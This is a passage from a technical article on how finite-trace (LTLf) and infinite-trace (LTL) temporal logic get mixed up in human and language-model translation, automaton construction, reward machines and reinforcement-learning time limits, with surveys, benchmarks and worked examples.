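Weinhuber and colleagues connect these prefixes to LTLf values. An infinite trace satisfies a co-safe formula exactly when some prefix satisfies it in LTLf with X as strong next. Every longer prefix then satisfies it too. An infinite trace satisfies a safe formula exactly when every prefix satisfies it in LTLf with each X replaced by weak next. At the end of an episode, only "true" is therefore final for a co-safe formula and only "false" for a safe one, while the other value may still change. Swapping the two versions of "next" would break both results, just as it broke the unfoldings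 of F and G.

A co-safe formula without "next" is true in LTLf on exactly its good prefixes. If it is false on a finite trace in LTLf, then by Bauer and Haslum's result it is also false when the last step repeats forever, so at least one continuation violates it and the trace is not a good prefix. By the same reasoning, a safe formula without "next" is false in LTLf on exactly its bad prefixes.

GF A and G(alarm → F reset) have neither good nor bad prefixes. After any finite patrol, the robot may keep returning to A forever or never return, and it may answer every future alarm or ignore the next one. Bauer and Haslum discuss a three-valued version of LTL that gives "true" on good prefixes, "false" on bad ones and "inconclusive" on all others. These two formulas are "inconclusive" after any number of steps. Bauer and Haslum point out that a planner could accept only plans whose goal is "true",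 which would guarantee the goal whatever happens afterwards. No finite plan could meet that standard for either of the robot's instructions.

### A padded trace and a continuing run

G(alarm → F reset) is insensitive, even though no finite trace determines whether an infinite run extending it satisfies the formula. Insensitivity compares a finite trace only with its own padding. The trace {alarm}, {reset} satisfies the formula in LTLf, and its padding, in which nothing else ever happens, satisfies it in LTL. But if the patrol continues and the robot never resets after a later alarm, the full run violates the formula. A time limit that ends the episode after the second step does not rule out that continuation.

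The formula from the previous section that only endless runs can satisfy shows how far apart the two questions are:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

De Giacomo and colleagues note that the formula is insensitive. This follows because each of its four parts is insensitive. No finite trace satisfies the formula, so no padded trace does either, and the two values agree only because both are always false. The test does not consider the alternating run that satisfies the formula in LTL, because *end* never becomes true on that run.

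For an insensitive formula, a tool can therefore skip the translation f but must keep the conditions on *end*. With these conditions, an LTL satisfiability checker reports that this formula has no solution, which is correct for LTLf, but without them it reports that one exists.

The same thing happens with the robot's two rooms. GF A and GF A ∧ GF B are both sensitive, but adding the floor-plan constraint G ¬(A ∧ B) makes the combined formula insensitive. It is false on every finite trace and on every padding, although an endless patrol satisfies it. PDDL 3.0 can also express such requirements. Bauer and Haslum's example requires every p to be followed at some point by ¬p, and every ¬p by p, which is impossible in a plan with a last step.

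*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* extends the theory to a logic with objects and quantifiers, where a formula can express that every alarm in the building eventually has a reset. In this logic, *end* is a property of objects and must become true of all of them at the same step. The validity test still works, and an insensitive formula stays insensitive when "there exists" is placed in front of it.

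The paper also proves that if two insensitive formulas are equivalent on infinite traces, they are equivalent on finite ones. It further proves that if a finite trace satisfies an insensitive formula, so does its infinite padding. Neither converse holds. The four-part formula above is insensitive but satisfiable only on infinite traces, so it is equivalent to "false", which is also insensitive, on finite traces but not on infinite ones.

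Equivalence transfers in both directions for a narrower class of formulas. For propositional formulas with negation only in front of propositions, the paper shows that two formulas whose only temporal operator is U are equivalent on finite traces exactly when they are equivalent on infinite ones. The same holds for two formulas whose only temporal operator is R. The result does not extend to formulas that mix U and R. For example, GF p and FG p are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones.

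## Why do translators mix the two logics?

A translator, whether a person or a language model, usually starts from an English sentence, a list of operators and the name "LTL". These may not specify whether traces end. Surveys show that some people carry habits from one logic into the other even when a question names the logic. The evidence for language models is less direct because it comes from the materials and software used with them. Most of the prompts, example formulas and scoring programs that researchers build around the models assume infinite traces, while some of the planners and learning algorithms that receive the formulas assume finite ones.

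### People who know both logics

Over three years, Greenman and colleagues ran five surveys and collected 3,139 answers. Two went to a class of novices and covered only LTL. The other three used a test that contrasts LTL with LTLf. Students on a course about self-programming agents at a British university took this test in 2023 and 2024, after a lecture on each logic. Researchers from a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in AI took it without an explanation of LTLf, though 11 of them described themselves as knowledgeable about it.

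The questions are about simple scenes, such as a panel with three coloured lights. In the hardest part of the test, respondents read an English sentence and write one formula for it in LTL and another in LTLf. They may also answer "same" or state that one of the logics cannot express the sentence.

| Survey | Respondents | Wrong written formulas | Share of written formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 (LTL and LTLf) | 22 | 38 | 21.1% |
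| Students, 2024 (LTL and LTLf) | 18 | 45 | 25.0% |
| Symposium, 2023 (LTL and LTLf) | 24 | 32 | 33.7% |
| Novices, first test (LTL only) | 31 | 41 | 66.1% |
| Novices, second test (LTL only) | 24 | 76 | 63.3% |

Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the surveys with each other because the selection of questions changed, so the symposium's 33.7% does not show that specialists know less than students. Symposium participants had 15 minutes to answer a random subset of the questions.

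The shares also include mistakes of every kind, in both logics. The most frequent labelled mistake among the formulas from the three LTLf surveys, with 20 cases, has little to do with the end of a trace. For "Red is on exactly once", respondents wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but allows it to be on earlier too.

Two classes of error occur only with LTLf. In one, which Greenman and colleagues call Length, the respondent requires too many or too few steps. For example, one question asked respondents to describe the LTLf formula red ∧ ¬X blue. One wrong answer was "The first state must be red and the second state must not be blue." That would be right in LTL, but in LTLf a trace with only one step, red, satisfies the formula. This mistake appeared in four answers, one of them from the symposium.

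Seven more answers misread G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which is similar to the blinking-lamp formula. In the example that Greenman and colleagues print, the respondent describes a light that goes off and comes back on, and adds that the trace needs at least three steps. But the formula is false on every finite trace in which the red light is ever on.

The other class, Last, covers the opposite mistake. Respondents had to write, if possible, an LTL formula for "Green is on in the final state". Six students wrote FG green, which is correct in LTLf. The right answer was that LTL cannot express the sentence, because an infinite trace has no final state. Nobody from the symposium made this mistake.

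Together the two classes account for at most 22 of the 115 wrong formulas that the three groups wrote, or 19%. Another 24 wrong formulas received no label, and a few of those may also belong to these classes. Nine of the 22 come from one question, about the alternating blue light. The groups did better on direct questions about whether an equation that holds in LTL, such as ¬X a = X ¬a, also holds in LTLf. The students got about 7% of these questions wrong in each year, and the symposium participants got 21% wrong. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a guess is right half the time, and respondents gave no reasons.

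Greenman and colleagues list several threats to validity. One author judged by hand which answers were correct. The two authors who sorted the mistakes into classes measured their agreement on small samples. Both student groups had the same instructor at the same university, and the symposium participants may have rushed. The questions were much simpler than real specifications, and respondents had no verification tools. The authors suspect that more complicated settings would lead to more errors. They published the questions, the catalogue of errors and the labelled answers as *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), so other researchers can recheck the labels.

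For the question of mixed logics, the wording of the test matters more than any of these, because every formula-writing question named the logic. The surveys therefore measure how well people write in a specified logic. They don't show how often people choose the wrong one when none is specified. For example, if someone wrote GF A for "keep visiting room A" with LTL in mind and then gave the formula to an LTLf program, this test would not record the mistake.

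### Which logic the translation systems assume

When the translator is a language model, the choice of logic can enter through the prompt, the example sentence-formula pairs, the scoring of the output, and the program that receives the formula.

Translation prompts rarely specify whether formulas should be read over finite or infinite traces. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a prompt that casts the model as an expert in LTL and asks for a translation. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), which uses small open-weight models, adds a one-word gloss for each temporal operator, such as "always" for G. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists the permitted symbols. All three papers make clear that their formulas are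 meant for infinite traces, but none of the prompts mentions trace length.

The prompt in *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) does give the model a clue about which logic is meant. It explains that GF means "infinitely often", which is true only in LTL. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, instead chose sentences to suit the logic. They picked 15 software requirements from a public collection, giving priority to those that involve reasoning over streams of states, because LTL describes infinite traces.

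Example pairs teach a model how to write each kind of sentence, and many pairs that are correct in LTL change their meaning in LTLf. Ma and colleagues print some typical ones from academic benchmarks. "Once red, the light cannot become green next" has the formula G(red → X ¬green), which has the same shape as the robot's rule against being in room B right after an alarm. In LTLf it also forbids the trace from ending on red. The 36 pairs that Cosler and colleagues collected from five experts contain further cases:

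- "Once a happened, b won't happen again" has the formula G(a → X G ¬b), which in LTLf forbids the trace from ending on a.
- "a holds in every fifth step" has a formula that demands an a at the start and, after each a, another one a fixed number of steps later. No finite trace satisfies it, for the same reason that none satisfies the blinking-lamp formula.
- Another sentence ends with the demand that c hold "infinitely often", which is impossible on a finite trace.

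None of these is an error in the dataset, because it uses LTL defined on infinite traces. But other researchers reuse the pairs. Andresel and colleagues, for instance, test their system on the same 36. A model that learns from such examples would plausibly write plain X where an LTLf formula needs weak next, though none of these studies tests for that.

Large datasets also separate formulas from the context that could show whether a run ends. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) published 28,000 sentence-formula pairs and fine-tuned models on "lifted" versions, in which placeholders replace the specific propositions. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the same technique in Lang2LTL, which turns navigation commands into formulas. For example, "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after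 visiting the bank" becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B". They note the advantage that lifted pairs can come from many domains. A training set could then mix pairs from tasks that end with pairs from tasks that do not, without labeling which are which.

Translators often don't know which program will receive the formula. In the Lang2LTL paper, Liu and colleagues define LTL on a "discrete-time trace" without saying whether the trace is finite or infinite. They then say that every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. But their list of planning and learning tools that can use Lang2LTL's output includes work by Camacho and colleagues, which converts LTLf formulas into DFAs and reward machines. They also cite a method by De Giacomo and others that takes LTLf specifications. Someone choosing from that list could send GF A to an infinite-trace planner and get a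 robot that keeps returning to room A, or send it to a DFA-based learner and get a robot that only has to end its run there.

Papers can even describe the same tool's output differently. NL2LTL, a software package by Fuggitti and Chakraborti, matches instructions to the DECLARE templates from business-process modelling. Cosler and colleagues describe those templates as translatable into a fragment of LTLf, while Andresel and colleagues describe the package as a translator into LTL. The difference is small for most of the templates, because 15 of the 18 standard patterns are insensitive to infiniteness as printed, but a formula that a user adds from outside the templates may not be.

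The table compares seven systems and evaluations. "LTL, no length" means the prompt names LTL or its operators but does not indicate whether traces end.

| Study | Prompt | Example or test pairs | Scoring | Program that receives the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LTL, no length (GPT-4 baseline) | 2,125 LTL formulas built from robot-mission patterns | Comparison with LTL reference formulas | Büchi-based planning in principle; any planner that accepts LTL |
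| Cosler and colleagues | LTL, with GF as "infinitely often" | 36 expert pairs, infinite traces | Agreement with the expert's intended meaning | A parser from an LTLf tool; no fixed program after that |
| Ma and colleagues | LTL, no length (GPT-4o test) | 112 aerospace requirements, infinite traces | Semantic correctness in LTL | No fixed program; NuSMV and Spot as examples |
| Andresel and colleagues | LTL, no length | Up to 137 LTL pairs for retrieval | Labelled LTL formulas | Satisfiability checker for infinite traces |
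| Bayat and colleagues | LTL, no length | 5,900 pairs from random LTL formulas | Equivalence in LTL, with Spot | Büchi automaton, then a controller |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | LTL, with two examples | 15 requirements, infinite traces | Human judgement | No fixed program |
| Saha and colleagues | LTLf as target | Four LTL datasets, filtered for LTLf | Equivalence in LTLf, with Spot | DFA |

Bayat et al. and Saha et al. each use a single logic throughout, so their pipelines don't mix semantics. A mismatch can arise when people combine parts from different rows, for example by training a model on pairs from the LTL rows and compiling its output into a DFA.

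### Finite traces under the name "LTL"

Some authors use the name LTL for the finite-trace logic. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a method that infers a formula from recorded runs rather than from English. The paper uses "LTL" throughout, including in the problem statement, and mentions the finite-trace semantics in only one sentence of its definitions. Finite-trace semantics suit the method because every recorded run ends, but a reader who takes only the learned formula and its label from the paper would interpret the formula over infinite traces.

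Their printed definition of "next" also shows how easy it is to get the end of a trace wrong. In that definition, X φ is true at step i if i is less than the length of the trace and φ is true at step i + 1. Steps are numbered from 0, so the last step's number is one less than the length. The last step therefore satisfies the bound on i, and the definition refers to a step that does not exist. The bound should be the length minus one.

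A learner of this kind searches for the smallest formula that fits the examples. Suppose that every good run ends with the robot in room A and every bad run passes through A but ends elsewhere. The very short formula GF A separates the two sets. On finite traces it means "end in A", which describes the data correctly. If the formula is labelled LTL, however, it is read over infinite traces and requires infinitely many visits to A, which none of the recorded runs contains. This example follows from the definitions; Fahim and colleagues do not report it.

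Saha and colleagues handle the notation more carefully, writing LTL with a bracketed subscript f where a statement covers both logics. They target LTLf because robot and vehicle missions are finite.

### The mismatch beside other errors

Before evaluating their own translator, Saha and colleagues audited four datasets from earlier work, most of it aimed at LTL. Their percentages imply 318 pairs in total.

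| Problem | Pairs | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Different meaning under LTLf, wrong formula, or formula that is always true or always false | 18 (5.7%) | Removed |
| Test pairs that also appear in the training data, all in one dataset | 76 | Removed |
| Words such as "first" that have a strict and a loose reading | 60 | Removed |
| Unclear references, such as "there" | 7 | Rewrote the sentence |

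They don't say how many of the 18 pairs were removed for each reason, so incompatibility with LTLf accounts for at most 5.7% of all pairs, and possibly much less. The three reasons can also overlap, since a formula that only infinite traces satisfy is always false in LTLf.

The figure does not limit how many formulas change their truth conditions between the two logics. One sentence that survived the filter tells a robot to avoid AP1 until it reaches AP2, and then to enter AP1 and remain there. The reference formula is

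¬AP1 U AP2 ∧ F(AP1 ∧ G AP1)

In LTL, the second half requires the robot to stay in AP1 forever. In LTLf, it is true whenever the trace ends in AP1, even if the robot arrives only at the last step. Saha and colleagues evidently accept "remain there until the trace ends" as the same instruction, which is reasonable for a mission with a natural end, but the difference matters if a time limit cuts the run short.

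Other problems in the datasets were larger. With five examples in the prompt and no further help, language models correctly translated 76.5% of the pairs in one filtered dataset. After Saha and colleagues removed the pairs that had both a strict and a loose reading, the figure rose to 97.4%. Some of that gain comes from testing on fewer and easier sentences, but much of the apparent error rate depended on how one reads a word like "first".

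Models also write many formulas that are wrong in both logics. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and GPT-4o translated only 49 of them correctly without examples. It recovered 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them incorrectly. Under one requirement, a navigation system in a certain mode must eventually output one of four types of computation. GPT-4o left out the "eventually", so its formula requires the output at the same step. In another requirement, it translated "unless the system switches to single module" as an extra precondition instead of using "until". Both mistakes are as detectable on a finite trace as on an infinite one.

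Newer models do better but still make such errors. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 67.7% of the sentences in Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%. Success rates were lower for larger formulas and for those with more deeply nested temporal operators. The wording of the English sentences also caused some of the errors. Human reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrased sentences, which raised the average success rate by about nine percentage points.

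Cosler and colleagues found at least nine ambiguous sentences among their 36. One expert wrote "b must hold in the next two steps" and meant that b holds now or at the next step, but the model's translation required b exactly two steps later. Fixing only the semantics mismatch would leave all of these errors in place. Unlike these errors, the mismatch can affect a translation that is entirely correct by the standards of these studies, if it is then given to a program for the other logic.

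### Why standard checks miss it

A syntax check cannot detect when the two logics are mixed, because they share one syntax. Cosler and colleagues check their LTL formulas with the parser from LTLf2DFA, a tool that converts LTLf formulas into DFAs. This is harmless for parsing, but anyone who then used the tool to convert the formulas would get an automaton for the finite-trace reading, with no error message.

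Equivalence scoring looks more demanding. Bayat and colleagues count a translation as correct if Spot finds that it is true on exactly the same traces as the reference formula. This is better than comparing strings, since a formula can be written in many ways, but the result still depends on which traces the scorer considers. The verdicts in the examples below follow from the definitions of the operators.

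| Reference formula | Translation | Verdict in LTL | Verdict in LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(red → X ¬green) | G(red → ¬X green) | correct | wrong |
| GF A | FG A | wrong | correct |
| GF A | GF A | correct | correct |

In the traffic-light example, the LTL scorer counts the two formulas as equivalent, although only the translation allows a finite trace to end on red. A benchmark could therefore give full marks to two models whose formulas behave differently in episodes. For "keep visiting room A", an LTLf scorer accepts FG A, which in LTL requires the robot to eventually stay in room A forever.

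The last row is the most troublesome. The translation is identical to the reference, so every scorer accepts it, whichever logic the instruction's writer had in mind. Equivalence scoring compares two formulas without any information about the run on which someone will later evaluate them.

Satisfiability checking has a similar limitation. Andresel and colleagues use the program BLACK to detect conflicts among translated requirements. If the requirements are compatible, BLACK can return an infinite trace that satisfies them all. It would therefore report no conflict in the earlier set of four requirements, which only an endless alternation between rooms A and B satisfies, even though an agent can never meet them in an episode that ends.

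An LTL check can also reject a correct finite-trace formula. The formula F(last ∧ A), "finish in room A", is a sensible instruction for an episode but is unsatisfiable in LTL. Andresel and colleagues' system sends conflicts back to the language model to resolve, so given this formula, it would presumably cause the model to replace a correct translation with an incorrect one.

The same issue affects planners that refuse impossible commands. Liu and colleagues gave a walking robot 52 commands, 12 of them unsatisfiable, and report that the planner aborted when given an unsatisfiable specification. Whether a command is satisfiable can depend on the logic. If rooms A and B do not overlap, "keep visiting A and B" is satisfiable on infinite traces but not on finite ones. Bayat and colleagues discard formulas that conflict with the layout of their test environment, such as being in the blue and green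 regions at once. On finite traces, they would also have to discard "infinitely often blue and infinitely often green".

Human review is the remaining safeguard, but it usually doesn't check whether the trace is finite or infinite either. Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English with fixed templates and ask the user to confirm the result before they compute a controller. The templates render G p as "always p holds". A user who reads "always the lamp is on" will agree to it whether the robot is to run for a thousand steps or indefinitely. Newcomb and Ochoa judged 450 formulas by hand with a checklist that covers the propositions, the temporal operators and their scope, and the logical order of conditions and responses. A reviewer using that checklist would catch a missing "eventually" but could pass a formula written for the wrong kind of trace. Back-translation works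 better when the template is explicit. A user who wants a single trip to room A would probably object to "visit room A infinitely often".

None of these studies measures how often language models choose the wrong logic, and their accuracy figures cannot be used to estimate it, because each study fixes one logic and scores every answer in it. A direct test would use instructions whose correct formulas differ between LTL and LTLf, tell the model whether and how the run ends, and evaluate its formula on runs of that kind. Greenman and colleagues' questionnaire already has much of this form, since respondents write a formula in each logic and may answer "same" or "inexpressible" instead. Testing which logic models use by default would also require a version that does not mention the ending.

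## Where does building a reward machine swap one reading for the other?

To train a robot to "answer every alarm", a builder converts G(alarm → F reset) into an automaton, runs it alongside the environment, attaches rewards and passes them to a learning algorithm. Each step involves deciding what happens when a run stops. Because these decisions are made in different pieces of software, some can follow LTLf while others follow LTL.

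| Step | Decision | Under LTLf | Under LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to automaton | When an accepting state counts | After the last step | When the path visits accepting states infinitely often |
| Automaton plus environment | What ends an episode | The end of the task, which is also the end of the trace | Nothing, unless the formula is already settled |
| Reward | When the verdict is available | At the last step | On a good or bad prefix, if one exists |
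| Learning update | What the future is worth at a time limit | Nothing, if the limit is the task's own deadline | The reward the agent could still expect |

### The alarm formula from automaton to reward

An automaton for G(alarm → F reset) needs only two states. It starts in *clear*, where no alarm still requires a reset. A step with an alarm and no reset moves it to *pending*, and a step with a reset moves it back. All other steps leave it where it is. *Clear* is the only accepting state.

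As a DFA, this automaton accepts a finite trace if no alarm is pending after the last step. As a Büchi automaton, it accepts an infinite trace if it is in *clear* infinitely often, which happens exactly when every alarm gets a reset. Both readings are correct for their logic, and they use the same diagram and accepting state.

The builder then combines the automaton with the environment to form the product, whose states are pairs such as (corridor, *pending*). The policy can therefore send the robot to the reset button from (corridor, *pending*) and have it continue the patrol from (corridor, *clear*).

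Deciding when to give the reward is harder. Under LTLf, the machine should give it if the episode ends in *clear*. But a reward machine reads only propositions, and none of the robot's five propositions marks the last step. The builder has to add one that does or let another program give the reward. Under LTL, no step is the right one for the reward, because the formula has neither good nor bad prefixes. Ending the episode at the first accepting state, or rewarding every visit to one, changes the task.

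### Büchi accepting states reused as final states

According to De Giacomo and colleagues, virtually all methods before 2014 for building an automaton from an LTLf formula started with a Büchi automaton or another automaton for infinite traces. They then had to convert it into an automaton for finite traces, and some researchers did this by changing only the acceptance condition.

Edelkamp proposed this shortcut for planning in 2006. He treated the Büchi automaton as a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which accepts a trace if at least one of the possible paths for that trace ends in an accepting state. Gerevini, Haslum and others took up the idea in a 2009 article on PDDL 3.0 and the fifth international planning competition, arguing that planners normally evaluate PDDL 3.0 constraints on finite trajectories, so the Büchi condition "reduces to the standard acceptance condition". De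 Giacomo and colleagues quote both passages and point out that this is incorrect if the accepting states remain those of the Büchi automaton.

Van der Aalst and Pesic's *end* padding, also from 2006, changes the input rather than the acceptance condition, so it gives wrong answers only for formulas that are sensitive to infiniteness.

The acceptance shortcut can fail even for insensitive formulas. An example is the four-part formula that only endless runs can satisfy:

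F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

The following Büchi automaton accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula. It has no arrow for a step where both a and b hold, so it rejects any trace that contains such a step.

| State | Step with only a | Step with only b | Step with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a (start) | Waiting for b | Stay | Stay |
| Waiting for b | Stay | Round complete | Stay |
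| Round complete (accepting) | Waiting for b | Waiting for a | Waiting for a |

On the endless trace {a}, {b}, {a}, {b}, …, the path returns to "round complete" after every b. On the finite trace {a}, {b}, the path reaches "round complete" at the last step, so the shortcut accepts the trace. But the formula is false on this trace in LTLf, because the last step has a b and no a occurs at that step or later.

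Using a different Büchi automaton for this formula would not help. Some infinite trace satisfies the formula, so in any such automaton some finite trace reaches an accepting state. If the builder makes that state final, the automaton accepts that finite trace, even though no finite trace satisfies the formula.

For other formulas, the result depends on the tool that built the automaton. PDDL 3.0 has a constraint "always-within", which can require every alarm to have a reset at the same step or the next one:

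G(alarm → reset ∨ X reset)

Two states, *clear* and *due*, are again enough. An alarm without a reset moves the automaton to *due*, where the only transition is back to *clear* on a reset. Every infinite path therefore passes through *clear* infinitely often, so making *due* accepting as well doesn't change which infinite traces the Büchi automaton accepts. After the shortcut, however, the finite automaton correctly rejects a trace that ends on an unanswered alarm only if *due* is not accepting. If *due* is accepting, it accepts that trace even though the LTLf formula forbids it.

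The shortcut works for G(alarm → F reset) with the two-state automaton above, and for GF A with an automaton that records whether the robot is in room A. A builder who tests only formulas like these would find no error. De Giacomo and colleagues show the error by example but do not trace any planner's wrong plan to it, so its practical effect is unknown.

Correct constructions were already available. The DECLARE software for business processes used a method that Giannakopoulou and Havelund published in 2001, which builds a Büchi automaton and then recomputes which states are final. That method did not cover the "next" operator, but Baier and McIlraith extended it to all of LTLf in 2006, the year of Edelkamp's proposal.

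De Giacomo and colleagues removed the detour with an algorithm that builds the NFA directly. Each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For the alarm formula, the construction works as follows:

1. The starting set contains only G(alarm → F reset).
2. After an alarm without a reset, the set also contains F reset. This is the state *pending*.
3. If the last step contains a reset, F reset is satisfied. The rest of G(alarm → F reset) is behind a weak next, which is true at the last step. The set becomes empty, and the automaton accepts.
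4. If the last step contains no reset, F reset unfolds to X F reset. Strong next is false at the last step, so the automaton rejects.

In this algorithm, the choice of logic affects only the values of the two "next" operators at the last step. The same automaton can also be used to test the shortcut for a particular formula, since a program can check whether it accepts the same finite traces as the shortcut's automaton.

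### Rewards that wait for the formula to settle

Some builders use progression instead of compiling a complete automaton. Progression rewrites the formula after each step into what remains to be satisfied. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it to train agents that follow many different LTL instructions. The agent sees the environment and the remaining formula. It receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and the episode ends in either case. The reward is 0 on all other steps.

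The alarm formula progresses in a loop. A step without an alarm leaves G(alarm → F reset) unchanged. After an alarm without a reset, the remaining formula is

F reset ∧ G(alarm → F reset)

and a reset turns it back into the original. These two formulas correspond to the states *clear* and *pending*, and neither ever becomes "true" or "false". The robot therefore gets 0 whether it answers every alarm or none.

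| Formula | Can become "true" | Can become "false" | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F reset | yes | no | 0 or 1 |
| G lamp | no | yes | 0 or −1 |
| GF A | no | no | 0 |
| G(alarm → F reset) | no | no | 0 |

A robot can still learn to keep its lamp on because it is penalized for switching it off, but GF A and the alarm formula give it nothing to learn from. Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge this for GF formulas, and the tasks in their experiments can all be completed, such as visiting letters on a grid in a given order. *DeepLTL* (2024), a paper describing a later system for following LTL instructions, says that most earlier methods cannot handle tasks such as GF blue ∧ GF green.

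Vaezipoor and colleagues define LTL on infinite sequences but add that LTLf also guarantees a verdict in finite time. This is true of a complete finite trace, which always satisfies either a formula or its negation. But their progression rules rewrite X p to p at every step, including the last. If the task is G lamp and the lamp stays on until the episode stops, the remaining formula is still G lamp and the reward is 0, although the trace satisfies G lamp in LTLf. The same happens when the environment ends the episode before the formula has been reduced to true or false, for example because the robot falls down a staircase.

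The paper's first definition of the reward, which gives 1 if the sequence of steps so far satisfies the formula, could also mislead someone who implements it. Under LTLf, an agent with the task G lamp would get this reward after a single step with the lamp on, and the episode would end there. The definition by progression, which the paper proves has the same best achievable return, avoids this by giving the reward only when the formula has become "true".

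For formulas that never resolve to true or false, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving "an appropriate reward" after a very large number of steps, such as a million. However, their reward definition doesn't include this rule, and the episodes in their experiments time out after 75 or 1,000 steps.

*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022) turned the idea into a rule and set the number of steps to the maximum episode length. Its example is G ¬lake, "always avoid the lake". If the agent has not touched the lake when the episode reaches that length, the formula counts as satisfied and the agent receives the full reward for success.

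For this formula, the rule gives the LTLf value. In LTL, the formula would still be open, since the agent could enter the lake one step later. The example leaves unclear what reward is appropriate for formulas that no finite trace can falsify. If a programmer generalised it to "whatever is not yet false counts as satisfied", the result would match neither logic:

| Formula | Situation at the time limit | "Not yet false" rule | LTLf | LTL |
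|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬lake | The agent has avoided the lake | satisfied | true | open |
| GF A | The robot is in room B | satisfied | false | open |
| G(alarm → F reset) | An alarm is pending | satisfied | false | open |

The rule also makes the reward depend on the number of steps taken, but the states in Xu and Fekri's formal model contain only the environment state and the remaining formula. An agent beside the lake is in the same model state at step 10 as at the last step, but it can earn the reward for having stayed dry only at the last step.

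Ending an episode as soon as the formula is violated raises fewer problems. Tuli, Li and colleagues did this in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022), with agents that play cooking games by typing commands. The agents receive up to three instructions: go to the kitchen, examine the cookbook at the next step, and complete everything in the recipe. Progression adds 1 to the game's own reward for each completed instruction and subtracts 1 for a violation, which also ends the episode.

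Only the cookbook instruction, of the form X p, can be violated. The other two consist entirely of "eventually" formulas, which progression can never reduce to false. A program that instead tested the LTLf value of the trace so far would evaluate the recipe as false at the first step and end the episode before the agent could start cooking.

Tuli and colleagues removed the bonus reward and the early ending, separately and together, to test what each contributes. They present the results as graphs, without stating scores. Either feature alone was enough to preserve performance. With both removed, the agent did not examine the cookbook, so it never received the recipe, and its performance dropped to that of GATA, the existing agent they had built on. In a separate test, GATA had examined the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 games. Tuli and colleagues attribute the benefit to the incentive to examine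 the cookbook, which the game itself does not reward. The experiment shows that ending on violation can help an agent learn, but it does not compare LTL with LTLf.

### The time limit in the value update

The learning algorithm makes its own decision about the end of a run, even if the automaton and rewards are correct. Many algorithms update their estimate v of a state's value after every step. If the step pays r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target y. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for a task that is meant to continue beyond the training episode:

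- y = r, if the environment ended the episode;
- y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit.

Here γ is the discount factor. If the software treats a time limit as termination, it also uses y = r at the time limit, which drops all future reward.

Suppose a reset after an alarm earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the time limit stops the robot when it is five actions away from the reset button. If we ignore later alarms, v(s′) is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The target is 0.99 × 0.961, or about 0.951, if the limit is coded as truncation, and 0 if it is coded as termination.

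The same step in the middle of an episode has a target of 0.951 under both codings. A robot that cannot tell how much time is left therefore receives conflicting targets for the same state, and its estimate settles between them. Pardo and colleagues describe treating such a time limit as an ending that belongs to the environment as a common mistake. This mistake replaces the return over an indefinite period with the return up to the limit, so the robot trains on finite runs even if its reward machine came from an LTL formula and a Büchi automaton.

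The target can also be wrong in the reverse direction. If the robot's shift really ends at the time limit, a reset after the limit has no value, so a target that counts it is too high. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues set y = r at every ending and add the remaining time to what the agent observes.

They compared the treatments in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move cost 1 point, and an episode lasted at most three steps. Only the handling of time differed:

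| Treatment of the limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Termination, remaining time hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even when it is too far away to reach in time |
| Termination, remaining time visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Truncation | Head for the more valuable goal, however long it takes |

The effect also appeared in simulated robots. A one-legged hopper trained in 200-step episodes, with the limit treated as truncation, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. When the limit was part of the task and the hopper could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

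Another of their tasks resembles "keep visiting A and B" more closely. A ball pushes a cube to a target, earns 1 point, and then must push it to a new target, without end. Pardo and colleagues trained agents in episodes of 50 steps and tested them for 1,000 steps. Agents that treated the 50-step limit as truncation reached far more targets than those that treated it as termination. None of these experiments used temporal logic, but they are relevant to reward machines because the update equation is the same whatever produces the reward.

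An agent with an LTLf task and a fixed deadline may also need to know how much time remains. On finite traces, GF A means that the robot ends in room A, so a robot that has something useful to do elsewhere needs to know when to return. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can earn 1 point by jumping into a trap, where it loses 1 point on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last step. If the episode has more than one step, an agent that cannot observe the time does best by never jumping.

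Published descriptions of a system may omit whether it treats time limits as termination or truncation. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of training environments for simulated walking robots, reports significant improvements from treating them as truncation and notes that this choice is often overlooked or undocumented. Gymnasium provides separate terminated and truncated flags, but the learning code has to use the distinction. If a programmer merges the flags into a single "done" signal and sets the future value to zero whenever it is true, every time limit is treated as a termination.

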